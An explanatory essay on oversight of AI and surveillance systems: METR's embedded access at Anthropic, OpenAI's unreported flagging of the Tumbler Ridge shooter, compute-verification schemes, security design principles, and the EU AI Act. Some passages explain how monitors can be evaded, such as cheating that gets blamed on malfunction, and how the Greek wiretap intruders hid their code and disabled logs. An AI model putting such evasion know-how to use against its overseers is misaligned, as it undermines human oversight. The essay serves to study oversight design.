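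Anthropic has since gone further. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. 春夏冬 reports that the team has six members, with company computers and office space. The team may publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require it to remove certain kinds of information, and has the final say on what counts, but METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

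An assessor's deeper access does not necessarily let the public check more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it implies.

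*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) questions METR's independence from AI companies. It cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have space. The essay also argues that METR has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

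The first objection is easier to answer than the other two, because METR published its critical October review while Anthropic still held a veto. Six people can read only a small fraction of hundreds of millions of transcripts. And although Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. A legal right of access would mean that oversight no longer depended on an invitation, and public or pooled funding would pay for more staff. Anthropic favours such funding in the long run, but for now it pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly.

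The METR team's access also excludes customer data, among other things. There are obvious privacy reasons for this, but it probably prevents the team from examining how Anthropic's staff treat the customers its monitors flag, including decisions that can lead to a ban or a visit from the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that the victims were her mother, her half-brother, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school.

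Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse-scanning systems flagged the suspect's account about eight months before the attack became news, and that the company banned the account without telling the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy law clinic, describes the flagged conversations as scenarios involving gun violence.

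OpenAI considered reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in June 2025, but decided that the account did not meet its threshold, according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The Standard quotes that threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting, which the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

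The software therefore raised a correct alert, and OpenAI considered what to do about it. Whether the decision was a mistake depends on what the conversations contained and whether the threshold was sensible. A threshold that requires a plan will exclude someone who writes about shootings at length but names no target or date. That person might be a novelist, a frightened teenager or a future killer, and the text alone may not show which.

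The company's reviewers could read the conversations but would not normally know whether the user owned guns or had worried her family or teachers. The police could have looked into those things but did not know about the conversations. The best argument for a lower reporting threshold is that it lets the police consider both kinds of evidence together. It is less certain that a report would have prevented the attack, since the police would still have needed grounds to act, and more than seven months passed before she attacked.

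The ban achieved little because, according to CIPPIC, Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through other accounts. Banning an account protects a company's service, but when the concern is violence outside it, a ban may only move the user to an account nobody has flagged.

#### The cost of a lower threshold

By 26 February, OpenAI had changed its rules. *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026) reports that the company said the new rules would have sent the case to the police, and that it promised further steps to satisfy Canada's federal government. OpenAI made the changes within about two weeks of the shooting, so the old threshold for referring cases to the police had been a choice rather than a technical limit.

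Once the outcome of a case is known, people can claim that almost any lower threshold would have caught it. To judge the new threshold, OpenAI would need to review all the accounts it had considered reporting but did not, including those whose owners never hurt anyone.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's investigators check 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 of the users are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, the company reports 200 users to the police, including 5 of the 20. Under a looser rule, it reports 5,000, including 15 of the 20. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop 10 more attacks, but it also exposes the private conversations of 4,790 more people who were not planning an attack, or 479 for each additional attacker reported.

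Many people would accept chatbot users being reported to the police if the police only made a discreet check and then deleted the file. Reporting looks much worse if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or if the report stays on a police database and turns up in a later job check. People who fear being reported may also stop describing violent thoughts to a chatbot. Some might talk to a doctor instead, but others might talk to nobody.

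The harm from reporting users depends on how many reports a company makes and what happens after each one. The company could require two investigators to agree before it makes a report, send only the relevant passages, and ask for a welfare check where there is no sign of a plan. It should tell the user afterwards unless that would endanger someone.

It could also let an outside auditor read a sample of cases from just above and just below the threshold, with names removed. The public learned how OpenAI had handled Van Rootselaar's account only after eight people had died. An auditor who read such cases every few months could question the threshold earlier and point out if the company had begun reporting too many harmless people.

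### Verifying how AI computing centres are used

Some proposals would monitor the computers used to develop AI. If rival governments agreed to limit certain kinds of AI development, each would want to know what the other's computing centres were running, without giving away its own secrets. An alert in such a system could lead one government to accuse the other of breaking the treaty.

Monitoring could be built into AI chips. A small circuit in each chip would record what the chip was running and sign the record with a secret key, so that an inspector could check where the record came from. Some commercial processors already have a related feature called a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can prove which program it is running. Anyone who relies on the signature has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever handled it in transit.

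Rival states are unlikely to trust all of them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that nobody has solved the problem of proving that an advanced chip contains no hidden sabotage. New AI hardware also takes years to arrive. The paper therefore proposes equipment that inspectors could add to existing centres:

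1. Network taps, simple devices attached to the cables between the servers, capture a record of every job.
2. The centre's owner keeps the records. The other side receives only signed hashes of them.
3. The other side picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching records.
4. Computers with no outside connection check these records, for example by running the job again, and release only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the job broke a rule.

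The owner can't choose which records the inspectors examine, and the inspectors never take the records away. Cankaya suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could replace the isolated computers in step 4 once the proofs are practical for this purpose.

As with audits of police searches, random checks are much better at catching repeated violations than a single one. If inspectors check one job in a thousand and always recognise a forbidden one, the chance of catching a cheat is 0.1% after one forbidden job and over 99% after 5,000. Cankaya relies on the risk of being caught to deter cheating.

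The design requires trust in physical security instead of trust in chips. Cameras, sensors or guards have to watch the building's perimeter, everyone who enters and the cables to the taps, and inspectors have to examine a random sample of the equipment. Each side can build its own devices to do the same calculation, so neither relies on the other's chips, and a mismatch between the results would reveal a fault or a fraud.

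It might be hard to tell why a hash fails to match. Somebody may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped one bit of memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. False alarms will soon wreck the agreement if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, but cheats can blame malfunctions if inspectors excuse every mismatch. Cankaya calls for extensive testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and for an agreed procedure for disclosing more and more information until the two sides can settle the cause. People would have to run that procedure, probably under great political pressure.

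| | Built into chips | Retrofitted to existing centres |
|---|---|---|
| What records the work | A circuit and secret key inside each AI chip | Taps on the network cables |
| What each side has to trust | The chip's designer, factory and supply chain | Guards, inspections, correct wiring and its own devices |
| Main unsolved problem | Proving that nobody sabotaged the chip | Telling cheating from malfunction, and resisting attacks nobody has tried yet |
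| Time to deploy | Years, because centres need new hardware | Weeks or months is the aim |
| Readiness | Related features exist, but rivals have little reason to trust them | A design on paper |

Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion, or ideally less than $100 million. The cost and deployment time are both targets, and nobody has yet built the complete system to test whether it can meet them. Cankaya calls the paper's analysis of possible attacks under-developed and asks security experts to look for weaknesses. The taps would also provide no information about a secret centre where nobody had installed them.

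AI companies could adopt one part of the design without waiting for a treaty. If a company sent its outside evaluators a hash of each day's agent transcripts, the evaluators could later demand a random sample and check that nobody had rewritten it. In reviews like METR's in October, they would no longer depend on examples the company had picked.

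## Whether oversight must be built in from the start: the arguments

Oversight can be built into a system from the first day or added once the system is in use, which is called a retrofit. Network taps on existing AI computing centres would be a retrofit. Rival governments may have to accept that because the centres already exist, but a road agency buying its first cameras can still choose between the two approaches.

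The argument for building oversight in has five premises:

1. Evidence that the system does not record is lost.
2. People can bypass controls that come later.
3. Late changes cost more than early ones.
4. Operators resist limits once they depend on a system.
5. People come to harm in the meantime.

Each premise holds for some safeguards better than for others, so the argument doesn't give one answer for oversight as a whole.

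### Evidence that nobody kept

In August 2004, intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches. They used it to tap the phones of the prime minister and about 100 other people for months. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, blame lost records for much of the failure to identify the intruders. The switches' transaction logs might have shown how the software got there, but Vodafone kept them for only five days because it needed the space for billing data. An upgrade in July 2005 wiped the access logs on two of the three servers that staff used to reach the switches' management system, and nobody had kept a backup. The company also destroyed its visitor books when their six-month retention period ended.

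Other records survived by luck. The switches regularly copied their whole memory so that engineers could recover from faults. Investigators used these copies to work out which phones the intruders had tapped, and who had called whom and when.

A sceptic could answer that an operator who starts logging next year loses only one year of evidence. Logging everything from the beginning also creates a privacy risk, and designers can't know which details will matter. The Greek case offers some support for this view, since the switches had a log but the company threw it away.

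But a system often makes its most surprising mistakes in its first year, and the people it harms then will need evidence as much as people harmed later. The operator also needs records from that year. If a road agency adds a second reviewer in the second year, it can't tell whether wrong fines have fallen unless it knows what the first reviewer decided in the first year. A basic log also costs little. At 1,000 bytes per entry, a log of the 2.7 million alerts that Queensland's reviewers saw in 2024 would take up 2.7 gigabytes without the photographs, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

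### Controls that people can bypass

The classic argument against retrofits comes from military computing. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about malicious users who have a legitimate login and try to get around the controls. It concluded that unless designers build security into a system from the beginning, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

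#### The reference monitor

The panel's solution was the reference monitor, a checkpoint between users and everything they might want to reach. Whenever a user or program asks for a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up the request in a table of permissions and allows or refuses it. For an invented number plate database, the table might look like this:

| | List of stolen cars | Camera sightings | Search log |
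|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officer | Read | Read, for plates in the officer's open cases | No access |
| Database clerk | Read and update | No access | No access |
| Auditor | Read | No access | Read |

The checkpoint is secure only if it meets three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every request goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to test completely.

Anderson gives the example of a Honeywell computer that failed the second and third. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write data, a program called the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. The operating system could have done the checking itself, but with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

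A retrofit most often fails the second requirement. Suppose a police force adds a box to its plate database's search page in which officers must enter a case number. Officers can still get the same sightings from a mobile app, from spreadsheets that colleagues have exported, or from a copy that a neighbouring force receives each night. The vendor's engineers also have a maintenance account. The designers of a new system can send all these requests through one checkpoint. Someone adding a checkpoint later has to find every route first, and may not know whether they have found them all. Anderson made the same point about teams that tested computers by trying to break in. They had succeeded every time, and fixing the holes they found gave no assurance that there were no others.

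#### Eight design principles

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out principles for protecting data from unauthorised use. The eight main ones are still a useful checklist for someone buying a monitoring system:

| Principle | Meaning | In a number plate database |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple | One program checks all requests |
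| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse unless a rule gives permission | A new employee sees nothing until someone grants access |
| Complete mediation | Check every request | Exports and maintenance accounts get no exemption |
| Open design | Don't rely on keeping the design secret | Outside experts can read the checking program |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys for sensitive acts | Two officers approve a search of six months' movements |
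| Least privilege | Give each user only the access the job needs | A reviewer of phone alerts can't search for plates |
| Least common mechanism | Let users share as little machinery as possible | The police and a toll company have separate systems |
| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy | Entering a case number takes seconds, so nobody borrows a login to avoid it |

Following these principles from the start doesn't guarantee success. Saltzer and Schroeder admitted, in a passage quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, that even systems designed for security contain flaws that let people bypass the controls. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, also finds that least privilege and separation of privilege became standard practice, but that simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". Those last two correspond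 to the requirements that a reference monitor be small and that every request go through it. A vendor's claim that oversight is built in is therefore weak evidence that people can't bypass it.

Some retrofits can also meet the requirements. Anderson's panel thought that a secure system for answering queries could run on an existing computer, provided that users could do nothing else on it, every query went through the checkpoint, and the designers and maintainers were trustworthy. Most police officers only need to query a plate database, so a force could close every other route to the data and put a checkpoint on queries. This doesn't require a new database, though it might annoy analysts who rely on exports.

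Some kinds of bypass work whether oversight is built in from the start or added later. Anderson's reference monitor depends on the system having correctly identified the user, so it can't stop an officer who borrows a colleague's login. An officer who adds his former wife's plate to a genuine case will also get past the check.

### What late changes cost

Many engineers believe that a mistake costs far more to fix the longer it stays in a system. The best-known source is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. In a common version of its figures, a requirements mistake that costs 1 unit to correct immediately costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. The usual explanation is that one sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, along with their tests and manuals.

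If that were generally true, it would be a strong reason to include oversight in the first specification. But *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that the evidence for it was old and thin. Nearly every reference the paper followed led back to Boehm's book or related work, which drew on large 1970s projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. The original data were no longer available to check.

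They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged when each mistake entered the product, when it was removed, and how much work the fix took. A typical mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes to fix if the team found it while reviewing the requirements, 10 minutes in the first tests of the code, and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. The times varied so much within each stage that these differences were not statistically significant. The only clear rise was for mistakes from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in the first tests of the code, a threefold increase and far less than fiftyfold.

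This is good evidence against a universal law but weaker evidence about retrofits, because the data stop before delivery and a retrofit comes after it. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep rises even before delivery, so the effect should have appeared in their own data. That counts against Boehm's curve, but delivery also adds costs. An agency that changes a working camera system may have to visit every gantry, renegotiate a contract, retrain reviewers and convert old records.

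The projects also had a median team size of six and lasted about two months, and all used a method that emphasises early reviews. About a quarter of the corrections were to documentation. A missing audit log is a much larger fault than one that takes 13 minutes to fix. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that mistakes in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not publish the data behind those ratios.

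Menzies and colleagues describe a missile defence system with a million lines of code in which design changes took only about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing, and the cost of changes rose slowly as the project went on. Boehm attributed this to the team's early work on the riskiest parts of the system's structure. Early design choices probably also affect how hard it is to change oversight later. Raising an alert threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 takes a minute if the designers made it a setting, but could take a year if they built the number into sealed hardware on 500 gantries.

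### Operators who depend on the system

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

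Part of the difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct efforts to control it. A camera system soon has a vendor with a contract to renew and police staff whose jobs depend on it. The treasury may have included the fines in next year's budget. A benefit office that has dismissed the staff who used to check claims by hand can't easily switch off its software, even if its managers want to.

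Operators don't always resist pausing a system. Essex Police paused live facial recognition over possible bias before the data protection regulator arrived. The force had other ways to look for suspects, which probably made the decision easier. Australia's employment department, by contrast, took nearly ten months to stop benefit cancellations after lawyers warned that they might be unlawful. Operators therefore depend on their systems to different degrees, and they can limit that dependence.

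That was Collingridge's own advice. He recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, rather than settling every rule before using a technology, because his dilemma implies that the early rules would rest on ignorance. Genus and Stirling explain his term "control cost" as the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Large units, long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure tend to raise it. A road agency could limit its control cost by renting twenty cameras for a year rather than buying a thousand, and by keeping enough traffic officers to manage without them.

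Collingridge also thought that past decisions about similar technologies could reduce early ignorance. Police officers have misused databases before, so a force buying a new one can justify logging searches before anyone misuses it. The dilemma is much worse for failures that nobody has seen in a comparable system.

### Harm in the meantime

The number of people harmed before a retrofit arrives can be estimated as:

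people harmed = actions per month × share that are wrong × share of those that the safeguard would prevent × months of delay

Queensland issued about 9,500 camera fines a month in 2024. Suppose that a similar system issues fines at the same rate, that 2% of them are wrong, and that a missing safeguard would have stopped half of those. The system would then issue 95 avoidable wrong fines a month, or 2,280 over two years.

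The same reasoning applies to the people a system protects. If the cameras prevent crashes, a two-year delay to perfect the safeguards could lead to deaths, while the agency can refund wrong fines with interest. Whether to wait depends on both the people early deployment would harm and the people it would protect, and counting only one group decides the answer in advance.

A refund is a good remedy only for harm that money can repair. It also requires records that identify the people who are owed one, so the first premise applies here too.

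An operator can reduce the harm and keep some of the benefits by starting small. With 5% of the cameras, about 5 people a month would receive a preventable wrong fine instead of 95. The operator could also begin with a trial in which the model raises alerts and people check them, but nobody receives a fine. The trial would still collect pictures of everyone who drives past.

### The case for waiting

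Some failures appear only in use. Before France's trial of video surveillance software, designers might have predicted needless alerts about abandoned objects, but probably not that cleaning equipment would cause so many of them. A trial without enforcement can reveal such problems, but it reveals less about what happens when alerts have consequences, such as which drivers appeal or whether managers press reviewers to confirm more cases.

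Early rules can also lock in the wrong safeguard. If a law required two reviewers, vendors might build systems that show both the same screen, which would waste much of the second reviewer's effort. Lawmakers might also require reviewers to supply the right answer whenever they reject an output, but this requirement did not improve accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

A built-in rule can also stay in force after the reason for it is gone. Australia's benefits computer kept cancelling payments automatically after the law had changed. A flexible system would have been easier to correct, though it would not have made anyone notice the change.

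Delay also means losing any benefit the system would have delivered in the meantime. If a bank's fraud detector would save customers 500,000 a month, three months of extra design work cost them 1.5 million. The loss is only as large as the system's real benefit, which operators usually have to estimate before they have any results, and the vendor often supplies the estimate. Even a trial may not settle how large the benefit is, as happened in France.

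### When intruders use the built-in access

Oversight requires access to a system, because auditors need to open records and overseers need to stop actions from outside the normal chain of command. Intruders may be able to use the same access, so leaving it out removes one possible way to attack the system. Telephone networks provide the best tests of this argument, because many include equipment for court-approved wiretaps.

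#### The Greek wiretaps

In early 2003, Vodafone Greece installed an upgrade from Ericsson, the Swedish maker of its switches. The upgrade contained software that could copy customers' calls and send them to the police. Ericsson also sold an optional program for managing wiretaps. Staff would enter each court order into the program, which created a log. Auditors could then compare the orders with the taps that were running. Vodafone had not bought this program, so its switches could tap calls without the tool for checking that each tap was lawful.

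Ericsson officials testified that the intruders altered 29 blocks of the switches' code. The altered code used the built-in tapping function to send copies of calls to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. To work unseen, the intruders also made an ordinary command followed by six spaces turn off both the transaction log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off.

In January 2005 they updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. The switch automatically reported the fault, Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the hidden code about five weeks later.

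Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Matt Blaze, a computer security expert, took the affair as evidence that built-in interception attracts abuse. Steven Bellovin, another computer security expert, agreed but also stressed the importance of logging and sound procedures, both of which Spinellis and his co-author had found badly lacking.

Both readings fit the facts. The tapping function saved the intruders from writing their own, and Vodafone had installed it without the program meant to oversee it. The missing program might not have exposed them, because they kept their list of tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory, where an ordinary comparison would not have found it. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend monitoring from a separate computer with its own software, so that intruders who control the switch can't also rewrite the evidence.

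#### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to provide for court-approved surveillance. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several companies' networks, stolen customers' call records and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group, known as Salt Typhoon, breached at least nine large telephone and broadband companies.

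Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* describes how the hackers behind these intrusions used an old flaw in Cisco network equipment and stolen login details. This evidence suggests that people are wrong when they cite the intrusions as proof that wiretap systems let the hackers in. Once inside, the hackers moved on to other systems, in several cases including those that support court-approved surveillance. A senior FBI official said that these were one of several targets, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024). The built-in access therefore made the intrusions more damaging, but the hackers would probably have broken in without it.

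The same case supports the argument for acting early. Gallagher reports that a study commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA withheld the study from the public for four years, and the government did not act on its findings. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication would have given Congress time to require security standards that could have prevented the intrusions. This is hard to establish, partly because one weakness described in the study was an old signalling protocol that, according to former officials who spoke to Gallagher, the hackers used for early reconnaissance but not to get in. Still, officials knew that the networks needed changes, and the changes were not made, much as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

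#### Limiting what an intruder could do

Surveillance records are also worth stealing. Early in 2026, someone breached networks that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, which the bureau classed as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). Security Magazine explains that the system held records of calls to and from particular phones and could reveal whom the FBI was investigating. A detailed log of police searches would be just as useful to a criminal who wanted to know whether officers were looking for him.

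The risk depends on what a mechanism lets its user do. A wiretap function gives an intruder access to people's conversations, while a stop switch only lets him cause an outage. An outage could be serious at a school or a benefit office, but it doesn't expose anyone's private life. An outside body that holds only the root of a log has nothing worth stealing. Designers can reduce the risk by preventing an auditor's account from changing records and by letting the stop switch only halt actions. The Greek and American cases are strong arguments against adding powerful access carelessly, but much weaker ones against logs and stop switches.

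### Not deploying at all

Some critics oppose certain monitoring systems altogether, no matter when safeguards are added. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that the only change to Flock's network of number plate cameras that people can rely on is to have "no network at all". It cites a Texas sheriff's office that searched data from more than 83,000 cameras for a woman suspected of managing her own abortion. Flock calls the reporting misleading and says that her family had asked the police to find her as a missing person. EFF replies that an officer still used a nationwide surveillance system to track her and gave the suspected abortion as a reason.

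EFF mainly argues that people can defeat every technical safeguard. An officer can enter "investigation" as the reason for a search, or reuse a real case number. Automatic warnings about suspicious searches come after the harm, and depend on each police force to investigate its own staff. Residents may also have some influence over their local police, but in a national network they have none over the thousands of distant agencies that can search the same data. Almost all of these objections would still apply if Flock had included the safeguards from the start.

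A deeper argument is that safeguards last only as long as the people in charge want them. A new government could change the rules on who may search records of people's movements overnight, but it couldn't search records that nobody had collected.

Refusing to use cameras also has drawbacks, because police may rely more on stops and informants, which can also be biased and are often harder to audit. Objecting to all plate cameras also means treating very different systems alike. A toll bridge that deletes each plate record after an hour is much less dangerous than a national network that keeps months of movement records.

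Evidence about benefits is also easy to misread. EFF notes that the system in Austin, Texas, produced hits on fewer than 0.02% of the plates it scanned, but with 75 million scans, that could still be as many as 15,000 hits. Police have no interest in most cars, so even an excellent system would have a low hit rate. To judge the system's value, the city would need to know how many hits led police to a stolen car or a missing person, and how many of those they would have found anyway.

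The case for refusal is strongest when the records of misuse would look the same as those of proper use, because no auditor could detect the misuse. It is also strong when the likeliest abuser is the government that appoints the auditors. An operator should consider whether to refuse before it chooses any safeguards, since refusing is easiest before anyone has signed a contract or come to depend on the system.

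### Fixed functions and adjustable rules

If an operator does go ahead, the arguments on both sides support building in recording and stop functions from the start and leaving thresholds and review rules adjustable.

Recording has to come first because nobody can recreate a missing record. The case for waiting makes recording more important, since an operator can learn from early failures only if it has recorded them. Stop functions also belong at the beginning because, if nobody predicts the worst failures, the operator will need a way to halt the system before understanding what went wrong.

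The right threshold, by contrast, depends on how many false alerts the model raises on real roads and how many of them reviewers can handle, and the operator can measure both once the system is running. The same applies to the number of reviewers and the time each has. The first settings should be cautious, but there is little reason to expect them to be right.

The reference monitor combines the two. The program that checks requests stays the same and has to be very reliable, while administrators can change the table of permissions whenever the rules change. A camera system could handle its review rules the same way. One fixed part of the software would hold every alert until the required reviews were complete, and a table would set how many reviews each kind of alert needed. The agency could then move from one reviewer to two without paying for new software.

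This flexibility also lets a manager lower the threshold to bring in more fines. The system should therefore record every change, require a second person to approve it, and reject settings outside a range the agency has published. As supporters of refusal will point out, a later manager could widen the range, although a limit set in law is harder to change quietly.

An adjustable rule can also go unchanged because nobody reviews it. Before launch, the agency should set a date or a number of alerts at which it will review the rules, and decide which results would make it change them. For example, it might promise to add a second reviewer if the first confirms more than 5% of known false alerts.

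### A worked example

Suppose, in an invented case, that an operator can build in a set of safeguards now for 1 million. If it doesn't, there is a 30% chance that it will need to retrofit them later for 5 million, after the system has already done 4 million of harm. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.3 × (5 million + 4 million) = 2.7 million

Building now is cheaper by 1.7 million. The table shows how far each input would have to change, with the others held constant, to make waiting the cheaper choice:

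| Input | Value in the example | Waiting is cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building now | 1 million | Above 2.7 million |
| Chance of needing the safeguards | 30% | Below about 11% |
| Retrofit cost and harm together | 9 million | Below about 3.3 million |
| Chance that the early safeguards are the right ones | 100% | Below about 37% |
| Benefits lost while building | 0 | Above 1.7 million |
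| Expected loss from attacks on the safeguards | 0 | Above 1.7 million |

Rejecting Boehm's curve wouldn't reverse this result by itself. If a retrofit cost the same as building now, waiting would still cost an expected 0.3 × (1 million + 4 million), or 1.5 million. Even a free retrofit would leave 1.2 million of expected harm. The cost of late changes would matter more if the harm were small.

Several modest changes together can reverse the answer. Suppose the operator is only 60% sure that it has chosen the right safeguards, and that if it is wrong, it faces the full harm and a retrofit as well. Building them would also delay the system by a month, losing 500,000 in benefits, and would create a 1% chance of an attack that costs 20 million. The expected cost of building now is then:

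1 million + 0.5 million + (0.3 × 0.4 × 9 million) + (0.01 × 20 million) = 2.78 million

That is slightly more than the 2.7 million for waiting. None of these inputs is extreme, so an operator that looks only at the original figures could be too confident.

The mixed approach works well when the operator is unsure which safeguards it needs. Suppose recording and stop functions alone cost 300,000. If trouble comes, they help the operator find it sooner, which cuts the harm to 1 million, and they reduce the cost of the retrofit to 2 million. With a 0.3 probability of trouble, the expected cost is 300,000 plus 0.3 × 3 million, or 1.2 million. Building everything now costs 1 million if the operator is certain it has chosen the right safeguards, but the expected cost is 2.08 million if it is only 60% sure, even without delays or attacks. With these figures, building the full set is better only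 if the operator is more than about 93% sure.

The result also depends on who pays. In the original example, the operator has a financial reason of its own to build now, because 30% of the 5 million retrofit is 1.5 million, more than building now would cost. If the retrofit cost 3 million, the operator would expect to pay only 900,000 by waiting, which is less than the cost of building now. But the total expected cost of waiting, including the harm to other people, would be 2.1 million, more than twice the cost of building now. An operator that doesn't have to compensate the people it harms may therefore wait even when early safeguards would be cheaper overall, unless a law requires them.

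## What the law requires, and by when

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design logging and human oversight into certain systems before selling them. But in July 2026 the EU postponed those requirements, and many systems already in use will never have to meet them.

Most of the duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including facial recognition in crowds, software that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit, and some police and border systems. AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Some monitoring systems are not high-risk. The Annex III entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud, and a roadside camera that looks for phones rather than faces may well fall outside the list too.

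A company can also argue that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the list, but it must document its reasons before launch. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer can't in fact overturn its output.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it and is usually the operator.

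### Logs

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 12*. The log must help people notice risks and major modifications, and let the provider and the operator monitor how the system works in practice. The Act sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification and leaves the choice to the provider for other systems.

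Even a log with everything on that list would do little to expose officer 22. If he uploads a photograph of his former wife and finds no match, the log only has to record when someone used the system and which database it searched, not the photograph, his name or his reason. Article 12 also doesn't require tamper-evident storage.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the same rule for providers. The purpose requirement may be more useful than the six-month minimum, because an operator will find it hard to justify deleting logs after six months if people have a year to challenge a decision.

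### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build a safeguard into the system, specify one for the operator to carry out, or both. For example, a provider could build in a stop button and tell the operator to have a trained person check each match. Either way, the provider must identify the safeguards before the system goes on sale.

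As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

1. understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

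The operator must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

These requirements correspond fairly closely to two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, causal power and epistemic access. They are weaker on the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. Reviewers who know about automation bias may still show it, and Article 14 doesn't mention managers who count rejections against a reviewer, though a regulator might treat that as a failure to support the reviewer.

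Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that a regulator can easily check whether an operator has assigned and trained an overseer, but can hardly verify that the overseer can catch a mistake. An operator could provide better evidence by testing overseers with known false alerts, though Article 14 does not require such tests.

Providers may also lack the information that overseers need. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for a hiring system. The system uses another company's general-purpose AI model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The system's provider is responsible for complying with the Act, but may be unable to get the technical details from the model's developer. It then can't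 pass them on to the employer, whose overseers have to judge scores that nobody there can fully explain. Punzi and colleagues based this conclusion on an analysis of the law and the supply chain, and did not measure how often the problem occurs.

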